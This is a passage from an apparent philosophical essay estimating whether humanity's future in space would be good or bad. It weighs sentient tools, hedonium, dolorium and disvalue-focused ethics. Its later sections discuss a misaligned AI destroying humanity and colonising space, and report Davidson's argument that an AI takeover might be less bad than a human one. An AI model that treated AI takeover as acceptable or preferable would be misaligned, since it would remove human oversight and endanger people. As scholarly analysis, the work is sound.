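If future agents care half as much about variety as we do, we lose only 14% of the value, which supports Grace's view. Most of the loss occurs when the weight they give variety is close to zero. The correlation between their values and ours is a poor indicator of this loss, since it falls only from 0.83 to 0.75 while our share of the value falls from 29% to zero.

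A more general guarantee applies if we scale our utility function so that our best feasible outcome scores 1, and the agents' function never differs from ours by more than $\varepsilon$ on any feasible outcome. Our best outcome then scores at least $1 - \varepsilon$ on their function. Whatever they choose scores at least as much on their function, and so at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$ on ours. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, we lose at most 10%. The guarantee doesn't cover $xy$ and $xyz$, because the first is highest exactly where the second is 0.

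*On the fragility of values* gives another example of robustness. An agent that maximises the sum of our utility function $U$ and some other function $W$ will give up $U$ only when it gains at least as much $W$. If the whole range of $W$ is small compared with that of $U$, the agent will create a world that is good by our standards. The essay concludes that values are fragile when someone tries to define them, but reasonably robust once they are fully included in an agent's goals.

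These results help only if the agents' values are close to ours for every outcome they could choose, including outcomes unlike anything in their training. Grace's comparison with faces doesn't show that their values would be that close. A program that generates faces produces typical ones, but a powerful agent looks for the outcome that scores highest, and that score may be badly wrong. The reward function "Mirage" failed in this way at one remote spot in its maze.

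### Orthogonal agents and their tools

The results that orthogonal agents aim for are neither good nor bad by our values, but these agents can still compete with us. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but if energy is scarce, each has a reason to take it from the other. A civilisation of orthogonal agents may therefore use up everything we could have turned into something good. Whether the result is better or worse than an empty universe depends on the side-effects of what they do.

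Yudkowsky expects any good side-effects to be negligible. He argues that valuable things appear because somebody who values them acts to create them, and that a universe nobody steers towards human values would be as dull as one filled with paperclips. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* objected that people produce large amounts of things they don't aim at, such as carbon dioxide. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention side-effects that have been good for others, such as the rabies vaccination of wild animals and the gains that self-interested people create for each other through trade.

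But their examples of bad side-effects are more striking. They judge that factory farming harms animals more than it benefits people who want to eat meat, and that slavery harmed slaves more than it enriched slave owners. Like these victims, future sentient tools could be useful and have little power to object.

If the agents don't care how their tools feel, we need to know how a tool would feel by default. In animals, suffering may well outweigh pleasure. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give three evolutionary reasons, which they credit to Carl Shulman. Animals try to cut pain short and prolong pleasure, so painful events are usually shorter and have to be more intense to teach an animal as much. A deadly injury can also cost an animal all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. And an animal that never tired of eating would neglect everything else, so pleasures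 evolved to fade. There was less need for a similar safeguard against animals switching off their pain, because learning to do that is much harder than learning to keep eating.

Designers need not copy any of this. Adding a constant to a utility function changes no choices, and something similar may be true of feelings that guide behaviour. Suppose a robot delivers 8, 9 or 11 parcels an hour, equally often, and learns from how good or bad each result feels. Its designers could set these feelings at 8, 9 and 11, at -1, 0 and 2, or at -12, -11 and -9. The differences between results are the same in each case, so the robot would have the same incentive to deliver more parcels, but its life would be good in the first case and miserable in the last. If more intense feelings used more energy, the middle option would use the least, and the robot's life would on average be slightly better than neutral.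 If the robot instead delivered 8, 10 or 11 parcels, the feelings that used the least energy would be -2, 0 and 1, and its life would on average be slightly worse than neutral.

This assumes that only the differences between feelings affect performance, and nobody knows whether that is true. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* asks whether artificial minds could run entirely on "gradients of bliss", with varying degrees of pleasure instead of pleasure and pain. The essay calls it very confusing that animals have both, and doubts that our robot descendants would bother to use gradients of bliss even if they could.

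Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more hopeful. They accept that happy tools might be much more expensive if suffering were important for doing a task well. But they think agents could avoid most suffering while keeping most of the productivity, so even a little concern for tools could prevent much of their suffering. The way people treat farm animals today is discouraging. Surveys suggest that most people are concerned about these animals, although indirect questioning suggests much less concern. Yet 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms. DiGiovanni takes such precedents as a sign that powerful agents may treat powerless beings badly even for a small convenience.

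A future could also go badly wrong even if the tools in it are happy. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if it is wrong to own a being that matters morally, it may be wrong even when the being enjoys its life and wants to do its work. If death is bad in itself, switching off short-lived digital workers could be an enormous loss. Whether orthogonal agents do harm in these cases depends on which of these views we would accept after reflection.

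### When the agents' own lives count

The agents themselves might also lead good lives. In 2018, Christiano asked whether an AI system could be morally valuable even if it didn't share our goals, and *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* later took up that question. Christiano also asked which AI systems would be good successors to humanity, and thought this might be the most important question for moral philosophers to work on.

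He described a deliberately implausible way to make such a successor. Developers simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show its members the real world and give them control of it. Nobody has designed these beings to want what we want, but they might be curious and kind to each other, and then many people would much prefer them to a paperclip maximiser.

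*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that people often dismiss the idea of a valuable unaligned AI because they picture the paperclip maximiser. It bases this partly on a Twitter poll, which is weak evidence about why people hold a view. But the paperclip maximiser is only one example of an AI that doesn't share our goals, and others need not be as empty of value. Doubts about whether such AIs are conscious would not make them worthless either. If there is a 70% chance that they are conscious, and their lives would be as good as ours if they are, the expected value of their lives is 70% of ours.

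We can value an agent's flourishing in two ways. We might care about its experiences, in which case a satisfied paperclip maximiser counts as one happy being, however much of the universe it turns into paperclips. Or we might care that it gets what it wants, whatever that is. If we would take this second attitude after reflection, its values are not orthogonal to ours, because we would see value in its success.

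Christiano thinks an AI's preferences matter far more than its experiences. If we are not glad that it gets what it wants, he doubts we will find much value in what it creates, since nobody will be trying to create what we value. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* makes a related point, expecting most future beings to exist for reasons other than economic production. If so, we could infer little about total wellbeing from that of AI workers.

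As Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue, the agents' own welfare is probably good even if they are selfish, because they have powerful means of satisfying their wishes and usually gain by cooperating. But sentient tools may greatly outnumber them. Trying to make AI systems share our goals could itself create victims. Bradley and Saad argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2024) that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting them become a threat.

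### Minds made to be happy or to suffer

Agents with parallel values might fill part of the universe with minds made to be as happy as possible, and agents with opposed values might fill it with minds made to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such minds to matter far more than sentient tools, because designers make tools to do a job and any feelings the tools have are a side effect.

The human body's energy use gives an idea of how large the difference might be. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Only part of that supports conscious experience, and only a small part of the experience is very intense. If a tenth of the brain's energy goes to conscious experience and a hundredth of that goes to the most intense moments (both fractions are invented), the body spends 0.02% of its energy on them. A mind that used all its energy for intense experience would then produce 5,000 times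 as much of it from the same amount of energy.

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), Shulman calls matter organised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy "hedonium" and matter organised to produce the most pain "dolorium". Let $H$ and $D$ be the amounts of pleasure and pain they produce per unit of resources, and let $h$ and $d$ be the shares of resources that go to each. If the remaining resources go to sentient tools, whose average welfare per unit is $\tau$, total welfare is

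$$W = hH - dD + (1-h-d)\,\tau.$$

Suppose $H$ and $D$ are both 1,000 and tools are unhappy, with $\tau = -1$. If 0.5% of resources go to hedonium and 0.1% to dolorium, the total is about $5 - 1 - 1 = 3$. This future is good overall even though over 99% of its resources go to unhappy tools. If the agents made no hedonium or dolorium, the total would be -1.

Shulman expects $H$ and $D$ to be equal by default. Memory, reflection and links to decision-making would require similar resources for pleasure and for pain. The evolutionary reasons for expecting pain to be stronger than pleasure don't apply, because hedonium and dolorium wouldn't have to guide an animal's behavior. Human experience may therefore lead us to underestimate how good pleasure could be.

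One commenter replied that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that pleasure might therefore need a more orderly state that takes more resources to maintain. Shulman answered that evolution tied pain to disorder because disorder harms animals, and that designers wouldn't need to copy this connection. Knutsson (2017) examined the claims about symmetry and energy-efficiency in a longer response, without disputing that future beings could feel much more pleasure and pain than humans can.

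The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* also questions whether the best pleasure is as intense as the worst suffering. If we mainly want to be rid of bothersome needs and desires, there may be no greater pleasure than being free of them. Some Epicurean philosophers similarly held that pleasure peaks at the complete absence of pain. On such a view, dolorium has no real counterpart in pleasure, however well engineers understand the brain.

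Part of the dispute is about units. We can measure energy in joules, but to say that a pleasure is as large as a pain, we must first decide how to compare them. Shulman suggests using the choices that agents make between them, or the number of neurons involved. If we instead call them equal when we are morally indifferent between getting both and getting neither, a disvalue-focused person will find that a unit of pain takes much less energy to produce than a unit of pleasure. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) puts the weight of suffering at roughly four to ten times that of happiness after allowing for moral uncertainty. With a weight of four, the total in the example above falls from about 3 to about -3. But MacAskill expects agents to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones.

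Agents may also make very little hedonium or dolorium. Another commenter on Shulman's post pointed out that selection would work against agents who spent their resources on bliss instead of expansion. The commenter also expected the amounts of hedonium and dolorium to rise together, because threats of suffering work only on agents who care about suffering. Someone then asked whether promises of extreme pleasure might be as common as threats of extreme pain. If they are, a link between the two amounts need not make the future worse on balance.

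### Complex value and simple disvalue

If the product model $xyz$ captured all of our values, an opposed agent could do no worse than set one of the factors to 0. The result would be no worse for us than that of agents who forgot about variety. A future can be worse than nothing only if it contains something that is bad in itself, such as suffering. DiGiovanni argues that this kind of badness is much easier to produce than goodness.

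His challenge is for people who think value is complex, meaning that a good future needs many different things at once. On that view, future agents may need far more resources to create value than to create simple pleasure, and they may fail even when they try hard. Many people would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that gave them perfect experiences of friendship and success without the real things, and would consider such a life worse than their own.

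Disvalue seems to need fewer ingredients than value. DiGiovanni cites the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who compares a world containing only intense mindless pleasure with one containing only intense physical pain. The first may be good but not very good, while the second is very bad. If that is right, most futures that get some things wrong will lack nearly all the value they could have had, but any suffering in them will still count in full.

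Moorhouse and MacAskill model a future's value as the product of five factors, which averages about 0.031. Suppose every future also contains suffering that is 2% as bad as a perfect future is good. Then 65% of futures are bad overall, but the average value is still positive, at about 0.011. If the suffering is 4% as bad, 78% of futures are bad overall and the average falls to about -0.009. The average depends on how much suffering there is compared with the value of the rare excellent futures.

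DiGiovanni accepts that these rare futures could make the average positive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz rely on a similar idea. They argue that good futures will contain more value than bad ones contain disvalue, because agents in good futures will optimise for what we value and hardly anyone in bad ones will optimise for what we hate. They don't claim that most futures will be good. The complexity of value weakens their argument by making excellent futures rarer and more resource-intensive. This objection doesn't affect someone who thinks only pleasure and pain matter, since pleasure would then be as simple as pain.

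The simplicity of suffering also doesn't guarantee that it will be common. Paperclips are simple, but we don't expect to find many unless somebody wants them. Suffering needs a cause too, such as tools that work better when they can feel pain. The argument therefore depends a good deal on how agents treat those tools.

### When even parallel values are not enough

On a strongly disvalue-focused view, a future can be bad overall even if its agents have the reflected values of most humans. Those agents might create a vast number of wonderful lives and accept that some terrible ones would result. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would reject that trade-off, so the agents' values are only partly parallel to that person's.

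DiGiovanni defends such views by appealing to the Very Repugnant Conclusion. If value is total happiness minus total suffering, a world full of very happy people who never suffer is worse than some world in which even more people do nothing but suffer, provided that the second world also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Counting suffering ten times as heavily doesn't avoid the conclusion, because ten times as many barely good lives would still outweigh it. DiGiovanni instead proposes that no amount of happiness can outweigh sufficiently intense suffering.

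These views also have awkward implications. If all suffering had this priority, a blissful world in which one person once pricked a finger would be worse than an empty one. Limiting the priority to intense suffering avoids this, but then at some point a slight increase in pain must outweigh every possible joy. DiGiovanni concludes that we should be very uncertain between the two kinds of view. He thinks people underestimate the case for the disvalue-focused ones, partly because evolution favours those who think life is worth its suffering. Critics reply that we can't imagine enough happiness to see how it could outweigh great suffering.

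If future agents fully shared a strongly disvalue-focused view, they would try to prevent suffering and would have little interest in filling space with happy beings. But on the strictest version of the view, the best they could achieve is a universe without suffering, which is no better than an empty one, and any accident that caused suffering would make it worse. On this view, agents with parallel values can have positive worth only if they could prevent suffering that would exist without them.

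## Combining the steps into an estimate

The value of a future depends on how much its agents spend on each kind of aim and on what each unit of spending produces. Let $p$, $q$ and $n$ be the shares of resources that go to parallel, opposed and orthogonal aims, with the three adding up to 1. A unit spent on parallel aims produces value $v$, and a unit spent on opposed aims produces disvalue $d$. A unit spent on orthogonal aims has a net side-effect $s$, which can be good or bad. If we count what agents spend on themselves as orthogonal, $s$ also includes their own welfare. The expected value of the future per unit of resources is then

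$$E = pv - qd + ns.$$

The earlier formula for hedonium, dolorium and sentient tools is a special case of this one.

As an example, suppose that agents spend 4% of their resources on parallel aims, 0.1% on opposed aims and 95.9% on orthogonal ones, that $v$ and $d$ are both 100, and that $s$ is -1. The total is about $4 - 0.1 - 0.96$, or 2.9. These inputs are invented, so the total matters less than how much each input must change before the total reaches zero. When the parallel or opposed share changes in this table, the orthogonal share adjusts so that the shares still sum to 100%.

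| Input | Starting value | Value that makes the total zero | Change by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel share, $p$ | 4% | 1.1% | 3.7 |
| Value per unit, $v$ | 100 | 26 | 3.8 |
| Side-effect per unit, $s$ | -1 | -4.1 | 4.1 |
| Disvalue per unit, $d$ | 100 | 3,041 | 30 |
| Opposed share, $q$ | 0.1% | 3.1% | 31 |

With these inputs, the sign of the estimate depends on whether the value from parallel aims exceeds the harm from side-effects. Opposed aims hardly matter here, but they could matter a great deal with other inputs. For instance, if side-effects were neutral, the sign would depend only on whether $pv$ is larger than $qd$.

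Brauner and Grosse-Holz name three main unknowns: how far future agents' preferences will overlap with ours ($p$), how good or bad a sentient tool's life is by default ($s$), and how large side-effects are compared with intended effects (the size of $v$ and $d$ relative to $s$). They conclude that the total is negative only on views that focus relatively strongly on disvalue. In this example, as in the earlier one about hedonium and dolorium, counting suffering four times as heavily as happiness makes the total negative if the side-effects consist entirely of suffering.

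The total can also be positive when the future will probably be bad. An average parallel share of 4% could mean that agents will certainly spend 4% of their resources on things we value, or that there is a 4% chance they will spend everything on such things and a 96% chance they will spend nothing on them. The expected value is 2.9 either way, but in the second case the future has a 4% chance of being worth 100 and a 96% chance of being worth about -1.1.

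Some decision theories reject that gamble. *Should longtermists recommend hastening* argues that we should give worse outcomes more weight than expected utility theory does, even if longtermists are right about what is good and only consequences matter. One simple rule that does this starts with the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement times the square of its probability. For the gamble above, this gives $-1.1 + 0.04^2 \times 101.1$, or about -0.9. The paper notes that risk-sensitive theories sometimes recommend hastening human extinction. Many people will take this as a reason to reject the longtermists' moral assumptions, but the paper leaves open whether they should.

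### The 40-to-1 estimate

On the strictest disvalue-focused views, $pv$ drops out of the formula, so the estimate depends entirely on whether agents could relieve disvalue that would exist without them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think agents could, because the universe may already contain things we would care about on reflection. They mention sentience in fundamental physics and things outside a computer simulation we might be living in, but they expect discoveries nobody has thought of yet to account for most of the importance.

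They test the idea with a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from guessed inputs. They first assume, as mentioned earlier, that future agents will spend 40 times as much on parallel aims as on opposed ones. About 1/40 of the combined spending, or 2.5%, therefore creates new disvalue. They then give a 20% probability to the universe already being full of things we would care about. If it is, they assume that agents will use 25% of their parallel spending to relieve the disvalue they find. In expectation, the share of the combined spending that relieves disvalue is

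$$20\% \times 25\% \times \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{40}\right) \approx 5\%.$$

The estimate also assumes that a unit of spending can relieve as much disvalue as it can create. Under these assumptions, future agents would relieve about twice as much disvalue as they deliberately created, so even someone strongly focused on reducing disvalue would have a reason to want humanity to survive.

DiGiovanni accepts the other inputs for the sake of argument but thinks we should grant a ratio of at most 10 to 1, which reverses the result. If the ratio is $k$ to 1, opposed aims get $1/(k+1)$ of the combined spending, and relief gets 5% of the remaining $k/(k+1)$. Relief gets more only when $0.05k$ is greater than 1, which requires a ratio above 20 to 1.

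| Parallel to opposed spending | Share that creates disvalue | Share that relieves disvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 1 | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| 20 to 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 10 to 1 | 9.1% | 4.5% |

DiGiovanni uses a lower ratio because people can create disvalue while trying to help. The agents who spread most successfully will probably like existence and want more of it. If they "help" extraterrestrials by greatly increasing their numbers, they may also increase extreme suffering. A disvalue-focused person would then have to count some of this well-meant spending as opposed rather than parallel. Starting from 40 to 1, reclassifying one unit in 42 is enough to break even, and reclassifying about one in 15 gives DiGiovanni's ratio. The two sides could therefore agree almost completely about what future agents will do and still disagree about the sign of the estimate.

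The other inputs matter just as much. If the universe has only a 10% chance of already containing things we care about, or if relieving disvalue is half as efficient as creating it, the break-even ratio rises to 40 to 1. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call their result an upper bound, since there may not be enough disvalue in the universe for agents to spend a quarter of their parallel resources relieving it.

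A larger problem is that the estimate leaves out new disvalue created as a side-effect. Suppose again that parallel aims get 4% of all resources and opposed aims 0.1%. Relief then gets 5% of the 4%, or 0.2% of all resources, which leaves a net benefit equivalent to 0.1% of resources. Orthogonal aims get the other 95.9%, so if a unit of orthogonal spending causes even a thousandth as much disvalue as a unit of opposed spending, nearly all of that benefit is cancelled. Even a small amount of suffering among sentient tools could therefore matter more than whether the ratio is 40 to 1 or 10 to 1.

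### Leaving the decision to later agents

If we don't know whether spreading through space would be good, we might keep humanity going and let wiser descendants decide. They could still choose to stay on Earth, but nobody could reverse extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the worth of leaving them this choice "option value".

They illustrate it with two equally likely moral views and two equally likely kinds of future agents. After ideal reflection, we might hold either a disvalue-focused view or a balanced view on which creating value matters too. The future agents might be indifferent to everything we value, or they might be good agents with exactly our reflected preferences. The table gives invented figures for the value of colonising space in each case.

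| Our view after reflection | Indifferent agents | Good agents |
|---|---|---|
| Disvalue-focused | -100 | -10 |
| Balanced | -5 | 100 |

If all four cases are equally likely and we can compare values across the two moral views, the average is -3.75. But good agents who reached the disvalue-focused view would see colonising space as a mistake and stay at home. This changes the -10 to 0 and raises the average to -1.25. Indifferent agents would colonise space whatever we would have concluded, so the -100 and the -5 stay the same.

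If the indifferent agents could also be persuaded to stop, the average would rise to 25. Only 10 of the table's 115 points of avoidable harm are in futures where anyone would avoid it. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* raises the same objection, that people in a very bad future are unlikely to be able and willing to reflect carefully on whether to continue.

To use the option, even agents with good values have to predict what colonisation would be like, resist strong economic incentives to expand, and coordinate well enough that no group leaves on its own. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore think option value has a threshold. A civilisation that is slightly wiser than ours but can't stop its most eager colonists gets no benefit from its wisdom. The decision may also come too late. DiGiovanni points out that a civilisation that has already spread through space would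 find it much harder to halt suffering there.

Option value is higher when our doubts are about morality rather than about the agents. If we trust future people but don't know how to weigh suffering against happiness, we can expect them to know better, but if we fear they won't care about others, we gain nothing by deferring to them. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between -0.9 and 0.9, and the option was worth only 0.07. A complete expected value calculation would already include this amount because it would predict the agents' decisions, so adding option value afterwards would count it twice.

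### If humans do not colonise space

So far, we have compared a future with humanity in it to an empty universe. But if humanity dies out, another species on Earth might develop a technological civilisation, or extraterrestrials might settle the space that humans would have used. We then have to compare the human future with what would replace it.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a formula for this. Suppose that human colonisation would create value $V_h$ and disvalue $D_h$, and that colonisation by others would create $V_n$ and $D_n$. They assume that

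$$\frac{V_n}{D_n} = r\,\frac{V_h}{D_h}, \qquad V_n + D_n = a\,(V_h + D_h),$$

where $r$ and $a$ are both between 0 and 1. A low $r$ means that the others produce a worse ratio of value to disvalue than humans would, because they care less about creating what we value and preventing what we don't. A low $a$ means that they produce less of anything that matters to us, for better or worse. If they prefer abstract sculpture to minds, for example, much of what they build may be neutral. Solving the two equations gives

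$$V_n - D_n = a\,(V_h + D_h)\,\frac{r\,V_h/D_h - 1}{r\,V_h/D_h + 1}.$$

A pessimist might think that humans would create 1 unit of value and 3 of disvalue, for a total of -2. If $a$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 0.2, the others produce 2 units of value and disvalue combined, in a ratio of 1 to 15. This gives 0.125 units of value and 1.875 of disvalue, for a total of -1.75. By the pessimist's standards, the others have much worse values than humans but produce a slightly better outcome, because they create less disvalue.

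This qualifies a claim in the article's main text that Ana, a pessimist who expects human colonisation to be bad, should find colonisation by others even worse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept in a footnote that this holds only if the others produce comparable amounts of value and disvalue. A pessimist should still expect colonisation by others to be worse than an empty universe. If the probability that others colonise space after our extinction is $P$, preventing extinction is worth $-2 + 1.75P$ to this pessimist, which is better than -2 but negative even if $P$ is 1.

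Optimists can't tell in advance whether to raise or lower their estimate of the value of preventing extinction. If humans would create 3 units of value and 1 of disvalue, the same $a$ and $r$ give the others a total of -0.5, and preventing extinction is worth more than it first appeared. If $r$ is 0.5 instead, the others' total is 0.4, and preventing extinction is worth slightly less because something fairly good might happen without us.

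DiGiovanni states the condition for pessimists more directly. If colonisation by others would be $x$ times as bad as colonisation by humans, preventing extinction does more good than harm only if

$$x > \frac{1}{P}.$$

If there is a 25% chance that others would replace us, they have to be more than four times as bad as we would be. In the worked case, $x$ is 0.875, so no probability is high enough. If the others produced as much that matters as humans would, and all of it were bad, their total would be -4, $x$ would be 2, and $P$ would still have to be above 50%. The true condition is probably stricter. A new species on Earth might take millions of years to reach our level of technology, and extraterrestrials might take billions, so they would reach less of space than humans could. Brauner and Grosse-Holz allow for this by lowering $P$.

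There is almost no evidence about $r$, since humans are the only known species that might colonise space. DiGiovanni notes that people have extended moral concern to strangers and partly to animals, but have also built factory farms and committed genocide. The case for a low $r$ depends on our reflected preferences being distinctively human, and several people who read a draft of the 2018 article thought their own would not be. If they are right, $r$ may be close to 1. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say humans might even be worse at coordinating than intelligent ants would be, and so more likely to lose control of AI, but they don't consider such specific guesses very robust.

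We also have to decide who counts as human. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, imagines billions of minds descended from scans of human brains, running on computers long after the last biological human has died. He suggests that if we mainly care about the values that govern the future, we might count future beings as human when their values changed from ours in ways we could endorse, however strange their bodies and minds. By this standard, a digital descendant whose values changed through reflection counts as human, while a biological descendant whose values drifted may not.

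The probability $P$ also depends on how humanity dies out. Mogensen points out that an engineered pandemic would be unlikely to wipe out distantly related animals, so another intelligent species could eventually evolve. If a misaligned AI system destroyed humanity, the system itself would probably colonise space. $P$ would then be close to 1, and a pessimist would only have to judge whether the AI would do worse than humans.

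### Would unaligned AI do worse than humans?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect nearly all moral views to prefer colonisation guided by human values to colonisation by an AI with arbitrary values. DiGiovanni, writing from a disvalue-focused perspective, very tentatively finds it plausible that an unaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* also challenges the preference for humans, arguing that making AI systems share human preferences might be roughly neutral by the standards of total utilitarianism. Few humans are total utilitarians. Apart from wanting children, people rarely express a strong desire to add conscious beings to the universe, and they mostly create them for other purposes, such as food. Many would also rather preserve nature than replace it with something that contained more happiness. If people controlled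 AI, they would mostly use it to increase their own consumption, and economic efficiency would determine whether the AI workers were conscious, just as it would if the AI were in charge.

The essay also gives reasons to expect unaligned AI systems to have experiences that matter. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and in humans, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, so it may arise in many kinds of sophisticated mind. AI systems that learn from human text will probably also pick up human moral concepts, even if they don't share our exact preferences, and some might be more utilitarian than we are.

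This argument is mostly about the formula's $ns$ term, the incidental effects of agents pursuing other goals. Critics of the essay replied that $pv$ matters far more. If minds made to be happy are thousands of times as valuable per unit of resources as minds made to work, we should ask who is more likely to make the happy ones on purpose. Even a small group of thoughtful altruists could then outweigh the rest of the economy.

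In one critic's simple model, there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours, with equal influence. If humans stay in control, your values get a thousandth of the resources. If an AI's values are a random selection from the million, the expected share for your values is only a millionth. The reply was that the same reasoning should make us fear our grandchildren, whose values we don't know either. But grandchildren share more of our biology and upbringing than an AI does, so their values are less like a random selection. The model also assumes that utilitarianism is just one arbitrary set of values among the million. If many kinds of conscious mind are likely to discover that happiness is good, the gap between a thousandth and a millionth mostly disappears.

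Some people who prefer humans are not utilitarians. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* accepts that alignment is much more clearly valuable if we care about people alive today, whom an unaligned AI might kill, or about the survival of the human species for its own sake.

The comparison changes again if the alternative to AI control is control by one person or a small group. Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he presents as a rough research note. He argues that current models behave better than people by human moral standards, because evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty while developers reward models for being kind and honest.

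But the agents that seize power are not typical. For example, suppose humans' values score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems' values score 1 with a standard deviation of 3, because we know much less about what AI systems will be like. If the scores follow bell curves and only agents below -2 would seize power, the humans who do so average about -2.4 and the AI systems about -3.6, so the AI systems that take over have worse values than the humans who do, even though AI systems have better values on average.

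Davidson describes this effect but argues that it is weaker than it looks, because whether an agent seizes power depends largely on whether it respects laws and other people's rights, and less on what it would do with the future. Developers might fail to make an AI system obedient and still succeed in giving it mostly good goals. Like Althaus and Baumann, Davidson suspects that malevolent people are unusually likely to seize power, and he thinks humans are more likely than AI systems to act from sadism or revenge.

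If Davidson is right, a human takeover would have a larger opposed share, $q$, and an AI takeover might have a larger orthogonal share, $n$. A disvalue-focused person could then prefer the AI even if the human would create more good. However, the experiments with bad advice showed that a little training can turn a pleasant model hostile. Davidson also warns that later systems may get most of their training from automated tasks that reward productivity rather than kindness.

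### Errors that change the answer

Counting orthogonal values as zero ignores the side-effects of the agents' spending. This is an easy mistake to make because their aims are neutral by our standards. In the first example, leaving out $ns$ only raises the total from 2.9 to 3.9. But if each unit of orthogonal spending had a side-effect of -5, the total would be about -0.9, and leaving out $ns$ would still give 3.9.

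Confusing preferences with outcomes can have a similar effect. In the first example, opposed agents do harm worth 0.1. If orthogonal agents used 1% of all resources to carry out threats that were equally harmful per unit, they would do ten times as much harm as the opposed agents without wanting any of it. And if 37% of the spending on parallel aims backfired, doing as much harm as it was meant to do good, the total would fall to zero. So we have to estimate $v$, $d$ and $s$ from what each kind of spending actually produces, and count threats either in $s$ or separately, but not both.

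Finally, the ratios of 40 to 1 and 10 to 1 are still guesses, even when they are used in a formula. Brauner and Grosse-Holz present 40 to 1 as a ratio in expectation, which already averages over their uncertainty. Using 40 only as a middle guess gives a different result. Suppose that ratios of 10, 40 and 160 to 1 all seem equally likely. On average, about 4.1% of spending then creates disvalue and about 4.8% relieves it. Relief is only 1.2 times as large as the new disvalue, instead of twice as large as it is at 40 to 1, even though the guesses are spread evenly around 40, with each four times the one before.
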